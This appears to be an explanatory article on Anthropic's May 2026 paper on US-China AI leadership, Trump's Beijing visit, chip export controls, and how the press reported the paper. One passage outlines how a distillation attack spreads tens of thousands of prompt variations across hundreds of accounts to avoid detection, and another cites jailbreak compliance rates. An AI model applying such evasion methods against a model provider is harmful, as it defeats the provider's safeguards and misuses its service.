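# Anthropic's "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership" and Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing

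## The paper, the visit and the dispute over AI chips

On 14 May 2026 the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, a policy paper urging Washington to widen the US lead over China in artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump was in Beijing that day for talks with China's president, Xi Jinping.

The trip was Trump's first to China since 2017, according to *Trump-Xi 2026 Summit* (2026), a collection of analyses from the Washington think tank CSIS. The state visit lasted from 13 to 15 May, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced in *US President Donald Trump arrives in Beijing* (2026). The Associated Press report *Trump asks Xi to open up China* (Boak, 2026) lists the subjects of the talks as the Iran war, trade and US arms sales to Taiwan. The dispute that Anthropic joined with its paper began before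 the visit, and is mostly about which chips American firms may sell to China and how Chinese firms get round the limits.

### The terms of the dispute

In the AI industry, "compute" means advanced chips and the processing power they supply. Developers need it to train AI models and to run them for customers. American companies design the most capable chips, and US export controls restrict sales to China of both these chips and the machines that make them.

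The rules apply to the sale of physical chips, so a Chinese company can still rent time on the same chips in a Southeast Asian data centre and use them over a network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a policy memo on the events of January 2026, describes this remote access as the easiest option for firms that cannot buy the chips. Congress was then considering a bill to bring some forms of remote access under export law.

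Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, traces the term to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who used it more narrowly for teaching one model to match the probabilities that another assigned to each possible answer. Developers today more often collect a stronger model's written answers and train their own model to predict them. They routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. "Distillation attack" is Anthropic's term for distilling someone else's model without permission, through large numbers of fraudulent accounts.

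Suppose a laboratory wants its model to get better at data analysis. Its engineers write a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to explain its full reasoning with every answer. The prompt looks like any customer's request if it is sent only once. The engineers send tens of thousands of variations, spread over hundreds of accounts so that none stands out, and train their own model to reproduce Claude's answers. Anthropic published a prompt of this kind in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and said that the huge volume, repetitive structure and narrow range of subjects give such attacks away.

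An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Chinese laboratories release many of their models this way. Open weights matter to a dispute that is otherwise about chips because anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards.

### What Anthropic argued

In the paper, Anthropic treats compute as the deciding factor in the contest. It says Chinese laboratories have talent, data and cheap energy but too few chips, and that better algorithms cannot make up the shortfall because finding them takes experiments that also need chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips made by Huawei, China's main chip designer, will have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet it says American models are "at least several months" ahead, and that the gap is this small because of smuggled chips, remote access and distillation attacks.

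Anthropic then describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects transformative AI, or systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". In the first, Washington has closed these routes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not get a capability that US laboratories release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has left the routes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are a few months behind. Beijing compensates for this gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap models and data centres abroad.

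The company makes three requests. It wants tighter rules and more enforcement money to curb smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, and to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It wants Washington to deter distillation attacks, for example by passing a law stating that they are illegal and by making it easier for rival American laboratories to share intelligence. It also wants the administration to keep promoting exports of American AI. It adds that a large lead would also make safety talks with Chinese experts more productive.

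The argument depends heavily on its explanation of the small gap. If China has a few per cent of the chips and its models are still only months behind, either the workarounds contribute a great deal or compute matters less than Anthropic thinks.

### Controls under three administrations

Anthropic credits the compute lead partly to policy "across the last three presidential administrations", but that policy has been less steady than this suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces it from 2018. Trump's first administration mostly targeted named companies such as Huawei, and in 2020 it extended the rules to any firm in the world that used US technology to make chips for Huawei. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department moved on to whole classes of technology, restricting advanced chips and the tools to make them in 2022. When Nvidia designed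 chips for China that fell just under the limit, the department restricted those too, in 2023. A year later it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on. Days before Biden left office, it issued a rule that would have curbed Chinese use of data centres in third countries.

Trump's second administration rescinded that last rule in 2025. It first required a licence for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and then in August 2025 approved its sale in return for 15% of the proceeds. In September, the Congressional Research Service concluded that the administration had "both tightened and loosened" the controls. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, according to the service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

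The framework had lasted through three administrations, but by the spring of 2026 the White House was moving towards selling chips. Anthropic listed "a loosening of export controls on American semiconductors" among the causes of its bad outcome. On foreign data centres, it also asked the administration to return to an aim it had dropped the year before.

### The accusation of February 2026

Three months earlier, on 23 February 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, saying they had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies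 that had seen the same behaviour.

The three companies' shares were very uneven. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total, and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek accounted for some 150,000, or less than 1%, although it had been by far the most famous of the three since its cheap model shook US markets in 2025. Its requests were unusual. In some, it asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer already given, which yields training material for a reasoning model. In others, it asked for inoffensive ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders. MiniMax was still querying Claude when Anthropic detected it, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

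None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Lichtenberg (2026) described a notably sceptical reaction in Fortune's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* and noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. It is fair to question Anthropic's standing to complain on these grounds, but the settlement has no bearing on whether the distillation campaigns took place.

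Sources disagree about how much the campaigns achieved. Anthropic wrote that the laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay published a month after the paper, argues that training on a stronger model's outputs gives a laboratory an efficient start on reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that ending it would not massively hamper the laboratories. Anthropic's figures cannot settle the disagreement because they measure how much the three companies took from Claude but not how much worse their models would have been without it.

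On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to list the companies responsible for unauthorised distillation and allow sanctions on them, and on 23 April the White House science office issued a memorandum on the subject (dates from Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). In the memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns. O'Brien (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that the committee's vote was unanimous and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American claims groundless. O'Brien also quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who compared picking out unauthorised distillation from ordinary traffic to "looking for needles in an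 enormous haystack". Chan thought that Trump might want to avoid friction with Xi before the visit to Beijing. When Anthropic asked for more action against distillation in May, the White House and a House committee had already begun to act.

### The alarm over Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it judged too dangerous for general release because of its skill at breaking into software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme for sharing the model with defenders, the company reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several weaknesses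 to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems first.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Some in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. But David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, said that this time the fear was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and called it a "step up"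 from its predecessors. White House officials expected to raise models of this type in Beijing, according to Tech Times (2026).

Anthropic used Mythos Preview as a concrete example of the value of a months-long lead. It argued in the paper that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. In its April announcement, Anthropic had already called the model another reason why the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI ...".

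Two Anthropic leaders gave different estimates of how long China would need to catch up. Boak and O'Brien reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder and the company's policy chief, expected Chinese open-weight models to have the same abilities in 12 to 18 months. Tech Times reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, estimated six to 12 months. If Clark was right, the US already had roughly the lead that the paper presents as still to be won, at least in this one field and against open-weight models.

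### Anthropic and the Trump administration

Anthropic was suing the US government when it offered this advice. The dispute began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Amodei insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that on 27 February, four days after the distillation accusation, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk. No administration had put that label on an American company before. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message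 about the dispute, and insisted that the company and the department had far more in common than they had differences.

Anthropic went to court in California and Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the order to all agencies. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the Pentagon's label and set oral argument for 19 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The paper came out five days before the hearing. The appeals court ruled for the government on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

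Mythos Preview had changed attitudes to Anthropic outside the Pentagon. On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and both sides called the meeting productive. One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's products. Another complained that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government".

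The thaw had limits. At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 30 April Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In the same article an Anthropic spokesperson spoke of advancing priorities shared with the government, including "America's lead in the AI race". The company had used almost the same words after the meeting with Wiles and Bessent. The lead over China was one of the few subjects on which Anthropic and the White House still agreed. Two weeks later Anthropic published a paper about it that praised the administration's AI Action Plan and officials who had championed export controls.

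## What happened in Beijing and Washington from 13 to 15 May 2026

Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Washington in May, so when Trump and Xi began their talks on the morning of 14 May, it was still the evening of 13 May in Washington. Senate Democrats (2026) filed their transcript of Trump's opening remarks under 13 May.

| Beijing time | Washington time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May, about 19:50 | 13 May, about 07:50 | Trump lands in Beijing |
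| 14 May, 10:00 | 13 May, 22:00 | Scheduled start of the talks |
| 14 May, 12:00 | 14 May, 00:00 | First meeting ends |
| 14 May, evening | 14 May, morning | State banquet |
| 14 May, 19:09 or 23:09, or 15 May, 02:09 | 14 May, 07:09, 11:09 or 14:09 | Anthropic announces the paper on X |
| 15 May, between noon and 15:00 | 15 May, between midnight and 03:00 | Trump flies home after tea and a working lunch |
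| 15 May, by 18:55 | 15 May, by 06:55 | First reports of Trump's remarks on the plane |

### The visit and the hour of the paper

China's vice president, Han Zheng, met Trump at the airport on Wednesday evening, with an honour guard and 300 young people lining the red carpet, according to the Washington Examiner's *China rolls out the red carpet, American flags, and military honor guard* (2026). The formal programme began the next morning. The Qatari newspaper The Peninsula published a schedule that listed talks in the Great Hall of the People at 10 a.m. and a banquet there in the evening. Avcioglu (2026) reported for the Turkish agency Anadolu that the first meeting ended at noon. The American executives travelling with Trump met Premier Li Qiang the same day. On Friday Xi received Trump at Zhongnanhai, the walled compound where China's leaders live and work, and Trump left that afternoon,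 according to Reuters (2026).

Trump was in the air by 3 p.m. Beijing time at the latest. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2026), has him speaking to the press on the plane at 3 p.m. but does not name the time zone. Bloomberg's *Trump Says Tariffs Didn't Come up in Discussions With China* (2026) carried his remarks at 10:55 UTC, which was 18:55 in Beijing and before 3 p.m. in both Washington and Alaska. The time in the record must therefore be Beijing time or close to it.

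Anthropic dated the paper 14 May and announced it on X the same day. In San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters, 14 May lasted until 15:00 on 15 May in Beijing, so the date alone leaves the Beijing time uncertain. A copy of the announcement shows 11:09 AM on 14 May but no time zone. X displays times in each reader's own zone, so this is probably the time wherever someone saved the copy. If that was UTC, as it might be for an automatic archive, Anthropic posted at 19:09 in Beijing, around the time of the banquet. If it was US Eastern time, the post went up at 23:09 in Beijing, and if it was US Pacific time, at 02:09 on 15 May. UTC seems the least likely of the three because it would have been 04:09 in San Francisco, though companies do schedule announcements for odd hours.

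Whichever of these times is used, Trump and Xi had already finished their first meeting, and Trump did not leave Beijing for about another ten hours or more.

Press accounts disagree about the sequence. ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* correctly placed the paper's release during the visit. MEXC's *Anthropic warns human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), a news item on the cryptocurrency exchange's site, said the warning came just as the two presidents "concluded" their talks, which is only loosely true because they still had Friday's tea and lunch ahead. *Anthropic vs China* (2026), a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, dated both the release and Trump's landing to 15 May. Trump landed two days earlier, and the release date is right only in Asian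 time zones, and only if Anthropic posted the paper late in the day.

Reports also differ on the length of the visit. Caixin Global (2026) called it a three-day state visit, counting every date from 13 to 15 May. UPI described a two-day meeting, counting only the days the presidents met. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's CEO Joins Trump in China With AI in the Spotlight* (2026) described a 36-hour visit, but Trump was on the ground for at least 40 hours.

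### Who was on the plane

The delegation included seventeen executives, according to *Who was on Trump's plane to China?* (Chapman, 2026), an Associated Press list that came from a White House official. Most ran banks, manufacturers or payment companies. Several came from the AI industry, mostly from hardware companies. They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the heads of Qualcomm, which designs chips, and Micron, which makes memory. Two members of the delegation had ties to companies that train their own large models. Dina Powell McCormick is the president of Meta. Elon Musk was there for Tesla and SpaceX, but he also founded xAI, which develops the Grok models, and Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* introduced him as "xAI's Elon Musk".

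Anthropic had nobody in the delegation, and neither did OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. According to Ben Smith of the news site Semafor, Trump had invited companies "that would benefit, broadly, from an open door to China". Anthropic does not sell Claude there and was asking Washington for tighter restrictions on China. This is a better explanation for its absence than its quarrel with the Pentagon, even though Hegseth flew with Trump, because OpenAI and Google had no such quarrel and were absent too.

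About a week before the paper came out, Semafor's *Trump administration plans to invite CEOs from Nvidia, Apple, Exxon* listed Huang's company, Nvidia, among those whose CEOs the White House planned to invite. By Monday 11 May he was off the list, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang skips Trump's China business delegation* reported that the trip would focus on agriculture, manufacturing and aviation instead. Trump then phoned him, and he boarded Air Force One at a refuelling stop in Alaska, according to OPB's *Trump's meeting with Xi comes with much fanfare in China* (2026).

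Nvidia's chips are the main target of the controls that Anthropic wanted to tighten, and Huang's presence on the trip made them part of the news about the visit. On 14 May Reuters also reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. Anthropic's paper is very unlikely to have been written as a reply to Nvidia, though a reader that day could easily have taken it as one. The paper runs to about 5,500 words, by the count in Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* (2026), and Huang had joined the trip only about two days before its release.

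### What officials said about AI

Before Trump left Washington, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were discussing official talks on AI safety. According to Tech Times, the White House hoped to "open up a conversation" on AI in Beijing but had not decided how formal any later talks should be.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went furthest in public. In a CNBC interview recorded in Beijing on 14 May, he said that "the two AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol for best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, meaning criminals and terrorists. David Lawder of Reuters linked this to the alarm over Mythos Preview, which had sent banks hurrying to repair their software. Bessent described a protocol that the two countries intended to write, so CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) overstated it by reporting that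 they had "unveiled" one.

He then told CNBC that the US was able to have "wholesome discussions" with China "because we are in the lead". He did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. He said keeping the lead was "of utmost importance". Washington, he said, would put American best practices and values into the protocol and "roll those out to the world".

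This is very close to Anthropic's argument in the paper that safety talks go better from a large lead. But Bessent described the lead as already large enough to bring Beijing into talks, while Anthropic thought it was too small and asked for measures to extend it. If Bessent was right, the administration could start talks without first passing any of the measures in the paper.

Bessent also said that the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their upcoming models, and called all three "very good partners". The Pentagon still labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk at the time.

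Trump spoke about AI later and more briefly, on the flight home, when a reporter asked what he wanted to get done on the subject. He answered, "we're leading by a lot, but they're second and they're very strong", and said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). Asked what kind, he said "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". When the reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, Trump replied, "Could be, yeah."

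It is hard to conclude much from Trump's remark. Within a few sentences he went from "possibly" working together to "we're going to work together", and moments earlier he had said that the H200 had not come up with Xi, then that it had. The remark shows that Trump was willing to describe AI as a subject for cooperation with Beijing, but not what Xi agreed to, if anything. China's account of the first meeting, as Avcioglu summarised it, put Taiwan first.

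Trump's tone on hacking was very different from Anthropic's. "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership" treats Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure as one of the main reasons to keep frontier models from the Chinese Communist Party. When a reporter raised the code that China has allegedly planted in that infrastructure, Trump first answered "you don't know that", then conceded that it was very possible and added that the US did plenty to China in return.

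The visit ended without a document on AI. Oelofse, Taha and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trump says no change in Taiwan policy as China visit wraps* that the tone was cordial but there were no concrete agreements, although China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of new joint boards for trade and investment. Melanie Hart, a former State Department adviser on China, complained in the Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* that bringing so many business leaders had made Washington look too eager for deals. Trump and Xi planned further meetings for the autumn.

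Semafor asked senators in Washington about the planned AI talks, and their answers did not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, thought such a channel would probably involve intellectual property theft. His worry is similar to Anthropic's complaint about distillation. Anthropic had already refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, its newest model, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cited.

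### Was the timing deliberate?

The Decoder wrote that "the timing is no coincidence". It cited no source, and its only evidence was that the paper had appeared in the middle of Trump's visit and during a debate in Congress over chip controls. *Anthropic vs China* has the same phrase as a heading, but the next sentence says the paper came out during the trip "deliberately or not". The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the release "inexplicably ill-timed" in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), which criticises the effect of the timing but leaves the motive open. Anthropic does not appear to have explained the date in public, and the paper never mentions the visit, the summit or Xi.

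The timing could have been deliberate in two senses. Anthropic may have chosen 14 May because Trump would be in Beijing, or it may have had the paper ready, known about the visit, and decided not to wait. The second is close to certain, since any company with a policy staff in Washington would have known about the summit that week. Only the first would make the paper an intervention in the summit, and there is little evidence for it.

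Anthropic published its paper after Trump and Xi's first meeting of the visit, which was late if it wanted to influence what Trump said to Xi. Others who wanted to shape the agenda had published earlier, including two researchers at CSIS with a proposal for the AI talks on 12 May and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations with a warning about Beijing's good faith on 13 May. Bessent, Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio were all in China with full schedules when Anthropic's paper appeared. Congress would have to pass the law on distillation that Anthropic requested, and most of its members were not in China.

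The most plausible form of The Decoder's suspicion is that Anthropic chose the day for publicity, because journalists writing about the summit would need something to say about AI. But the paper doesn't mention the visit, and even one sentence about the talks would have made it easier for them to use. This omission doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic was in court against the government and had only just begun to repair its relations with the White House, so it had good reason to avoid seeming to correct the president while he was abroad.

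The paper's contents give a better clue to the date. Anthropic cites the White House memorandum on distillation and the unanimous House committee vote, both from late April. It also writes that, thanks to Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs "last month" than in all of 2025. Anthropic released that model to its partners in April, so it wrote or revised that sentence in May. A paper that covered events from late April and was still being edited in early May would be ready around the middle of the month, regardless of the president's travel plans.

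Anthropic also gave its own reason for publishing that spring, writing that Mythos Preview signalled a period of acceleration that "makes policy action even more urgent". Congress had bills on distillation and remote access before it. So many events fell close together that almost any publication date would have looked meaningful. Published a week later, the paper would have come out just after the hearing in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, and three weeks earlier it would have coincided with the House vote. Trump was first due in Beijing in April, but the Iran war delayed him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Who are the tech executives flying to China with Trump* (2026). If he had gone then, a paper in mid-May would have followed the visit by weeks.

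The argument also predates the summit. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, points out that Amodei posted a version of the two-scenarios essay in January 2025, 16 months before Trump went to Beijing. That version had transformative AI arriving in 2026 or 2027.

Bessent's interview is probably the strongest hint of coordination, since he made Anthropic's argument about negotiating from ahead on the day Anthropic published it. He had met Amodei on 17 April, and his department had been working with banks on the consequences of Mythos Preview. But regular contact of this kind would also explain why the two sounded alike, without any agreement about a date. Most likely, Anthropic finished the paper in early May for an audience in Congress and the administration, knew it would come out during the summit, and saw no reason to delay it.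 An invitation or embargo notice to journalists that mentioned the summit would be enough to overturn this account.

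## How the press in the US, India, Europe and Japan reported the paper

Most of the outlets that covered Anthropic's paper summarised it without seeking views from outside the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028* and Punjab Kesari's *AI Leadership Race* (2026), both from Indian newspapers, are typical. They set out the two scenarios and the company's requests but don't mention that Trump was in Beijing. ThePrint, a news site in New Delhi, did mention the visit, and compared the Chinese military's plans for AI with the Pentagon's. The Decoder, a German site that covers only AI, reported more of the paper's figures than the others.

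The sharpest criticism came from Britain and Italy. Robinson (2026) attacked the paper's reasoning in *Anthropic urges Uncle Sam to kneecap China's AI ambitions before 2028*, published by the technology site The Register. In the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, Saporiti's *AI according to Anthropic* complained that the company had forgotten Europe. The Slovenian site Siol published *Svarilo pred Kitajsko* (2026) ("A warning about China"). In Greece, Newsbeast published *Η Κίνα σε τροχιά να ξεπεράσει τις ΗΠΑ στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* ("China on course to overtake the US in artificial intelligence").

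In the US, Business Insider, eWeek, Interesting Engineering and Sherwood News, which the stockbroker Robinhood owns, covered the paper. NewsBytes and Digit covered it in India, and the portal Livedoor did so in Japan. Two other reports had no clear country of origin. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted an article without naming its publisher, and Particle.news' *Anthropic Warns of 2028 AGI* summarized the news in five points.

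| Outlet | Country | Date (2026) | Claim in the headline | Uses "AGI"? | Mentions the visit? | Critic or commercial interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThePrint | India | By 15 May | China must not get ahead | No | Yes | No |
| Punjab Kesari | India | 15 May | US and China compete for AI leadership by 2028 | No | No | No |
| Financial Express | India | By 18 May | AGI could arrive by 2028 | Yes | No | No |
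| The Register, Robinson | UK | 15 May | Anthropic wants the US to "kneecap" Chinese AI | No | Yes | Yes, the writer's own criticism |
| The Decoder | Germany | Undated | A now-or-never moment for Washington | No | Yes | No |
| Il Sole 24 Ore, Saporiti | Italy | Undated | Cybersecurity is at risk if China catches up | No | Yes | Yes, the revenue of AI companies |
| Siol, *Svarilo pred Kitajsko* | Slovenia | 20 May | The worst possible scenario for 2028 | No | Yes, in the wrong order | No |
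| Newsbeast | Greece | Undated | China is on course to overtake the US by 2028 | No | No | No |
| Sherwood News | US | 15 May or later | Anthropic does not want the US to help China | No | Yes | No, but notes the lawsuit |
| MEXC | Repost | 16 May | Human-level AI could arrive by 2028 | No | Yes | Yes, one named critic |
| Particle.news | Aggregator | Undated | AGI in 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unnamed analysts |

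### How "AGI" entered the headlines

Financial Express replaced Anthropic's term "transformative AI systems" with AGI, or artificial general intelligence, in its headline and first sentence. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and Anthropic never uses the term in the paper. Anthropic expects transformative AI systems to have arrived by 2028, and explains their level with Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses in a data centre. Financial Express also defined AGI as a system that can learn and reason across many fields with human-like intelligence and needs no separate training for each task, a definition that does not come from the paper.

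The swap is partly justified. AI that amounted to a country of geniuses would pass almost any test for AGI, and Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, likened Amodei's 2025 definition of transformative AI to other people's forecasts of AGI. But Financial Express's definition of AGI is much easier to meet than Anthropic's phrase. The newspaper contrasted AGI with today's tools, which it described as built for specific jobs, but by 2026 hundreds of millions of people were already using a single chatbot to write code, translate letters and plan holidays. A reader who went by the newspaper's definition might think Anthropic was predicting little more than such a chatbot, when it was predicting something closer to a very large workforce of experts.

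Financial Express also weakened the forecast. In the paper, Anthropic expects the technology to exist by 2028. The newspaper used a more famous term, AGI, and wrote that it "could become a reality as early as 2028", which presents 2028 as the earliest possible date, not one by which the technology is expected.

The headline also made the arrival of transformative AI the main news and the policy advice secondary. Most of the paper is about chips, distillation and what Washington should do about them, and it treats that arrival as an assumption that makes those questions urgent. Anthropic does little to defend the date it gives. It points to scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and to the growing use of AI in building new AI.

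The word probably spread by copying. The article that MEXC reposted has "human-level AI" in its headline where Financial Express has AGI, but the two texts are otherwise very similar. Both say Anthropic foresees systems with expert human skill in science, engineering and cybersecurity, a forecast that the paper does not make in those terms. Both say that gaps in chip controls, overseas computing and access to models, in that order, could shrink the American advantage. They also list the same dangers of authoritarian AI in the same order, starting with surveillance, cyberattacks and control of the population. Either one writer worked from the other's article or both worked from a third. Financial Express put "nation of geniuses" in quotation marks, although Anthropic's phrase is "country of geniuses", an easy slip for someone rewording another report.

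The Indian trade site TelecomLive then republished the Financial Express text on 18 May as *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The two Indian headlines that announce AGI therefore reflect one newsroom's choice. ThePrint instead kept Anthropic's adjective and wrote of "transformative systems", and Punjab Kesari wrote of "the transformative power of AI".

### Would China overtake the US, or only stay close?

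Newsbeast's headline went further than the paper, but Anthropic had made that mistake easy to make. The short introduction at the top of its web page says Chinese companies end up "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America" if Washington does not act. In the full paper, lower on the same page, Chinese models in that scenario are "only a few months behind" and "slightly less capable than US models".

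Some outlets' accounts of the second scenario matched the paper's introduction, and others matched the scenario itself. Robinson wrote that China overtakes the US, and Punjab Kesari wrote that China could "catch up or even surpass" it, which are both fair reports of the introduction. The Decoder wrote of near-parity, and Financial Express of a China that remains close to the cutting edge, which are fair reports of the scenario. Siol included both versions. Its article opens with China taking first place in the world's AI industry, but its summary of the scenario has the two countries practically level.

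Newsbeast also dropped Anthropic's condition that the outcome depends on Washington, and its headline described China as already on its way. The headline is more defensible than it looks, because Anthropic wrote that the bad scenario happens if policymakers fail to build on the existing lead. Without new policy, then, China is on course to stay close behind the US, but the full paper never puts it ahead. Newsbeast credited the American site Interesting Engineering for part of its article.

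In the full paper, Chinese models are a little worse, but China still gains through faster adoption and cheap exports. A reader can dispute that without disputing the quality of the models. In the overtaking version, China has the best AI, so the argument doesn't depend on adoption. Sherwood News conveyed the point about adoption better than most by quoting Anthropic's warning that faster adoption could outweigh "an intelligence deficit".

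More reports were unclear or wrong about the size of today's lead than made the error about AGI. Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead and says new measures could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. Seven of the eleven reports gave the larger figure, but only The Decoder clearly presented it as the result of the measures. The other six (Sherwood News, Financial Express, Il Sole 24 Ore, Siol, MEXC and Particle.news) wrote that the US would keep, maintain or stay at a lead of that length, and a Chinese state newspaper used the same wording. "Maintain" can mean holding a lead once it exists, so most of these sentences are loose rather than wrong. Sherwood News was wrong, since it described a gap of 12 to 24 months "that experts currently see".

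Anthropic's phrase "lock in a 12-24 month lead" probably encouraged this. But the two readings support different policies. If the lead were already one to two years, Washington would only need to avoid loosening the rules. If it is about six months, Washington has to double or quadruple it, and has no chance of doing so without new laws and much tougher enforcement. Anthropic argues for new measures in the paper, and six of the reports made them look less necessary than Anthropic thinks they are.

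Siol's article also misreported two of Anthropic's claims about chips. Anthropic cites a study's estimate that, under stronger restrictions, America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Siol wrote in *Svarilo pred Kitajsko* that the gap would grow to 11 times what it is today. If the US now had five times as much compute as China, the study's figure would mean that the ratio roughly doubles, while Siol's would mean a ratio of more than forty to one. Siol also wrote that Anthropic had warned that China might be able to make the most advanced chips fairly soon. Anthropic actually sees little evidence that China's chip industry will challenge the American lead, and thinks the gap is widening.

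Sherwood News reversed one of the paper's points about safety. It reported that Chinese companies were starting to keep their models proprietary, and that this could greatly increase the risk of someone using AI to develop biological or nuclear weapons. The paper mentions the move away from open models only as a sign that open models are hard to make money from. It attributes the weapons risk to releasing models openly, because users can then remove the safeguards. By Anthropic's reasoning, a Chinese laboratory that stopped releasing its models openly would lower that risk.

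The Decoder was accurate on most points. It reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. But it left out Anthropic's figure for American models in the same test, 8%, which readers need to judge whether 94% is unusual.

### The Register's charge of inconsistency

Robinson wrote the most hostile of these reports, and his main charge is that Anthropic complains of something it does itself. He writes that accusing China of copying "shows a staggering lack of self-awareness" in an industry that trains its models on other people's content. The Register had made the same point in February, after Anthropic accused the three Chinese laboratories. Anthropic built Claude largely from text that other people wrote, mostly without asking them. If that is acceptable, it is not obvious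 why a Chinese company should not be allowed to train a model on text that Claude wrote.

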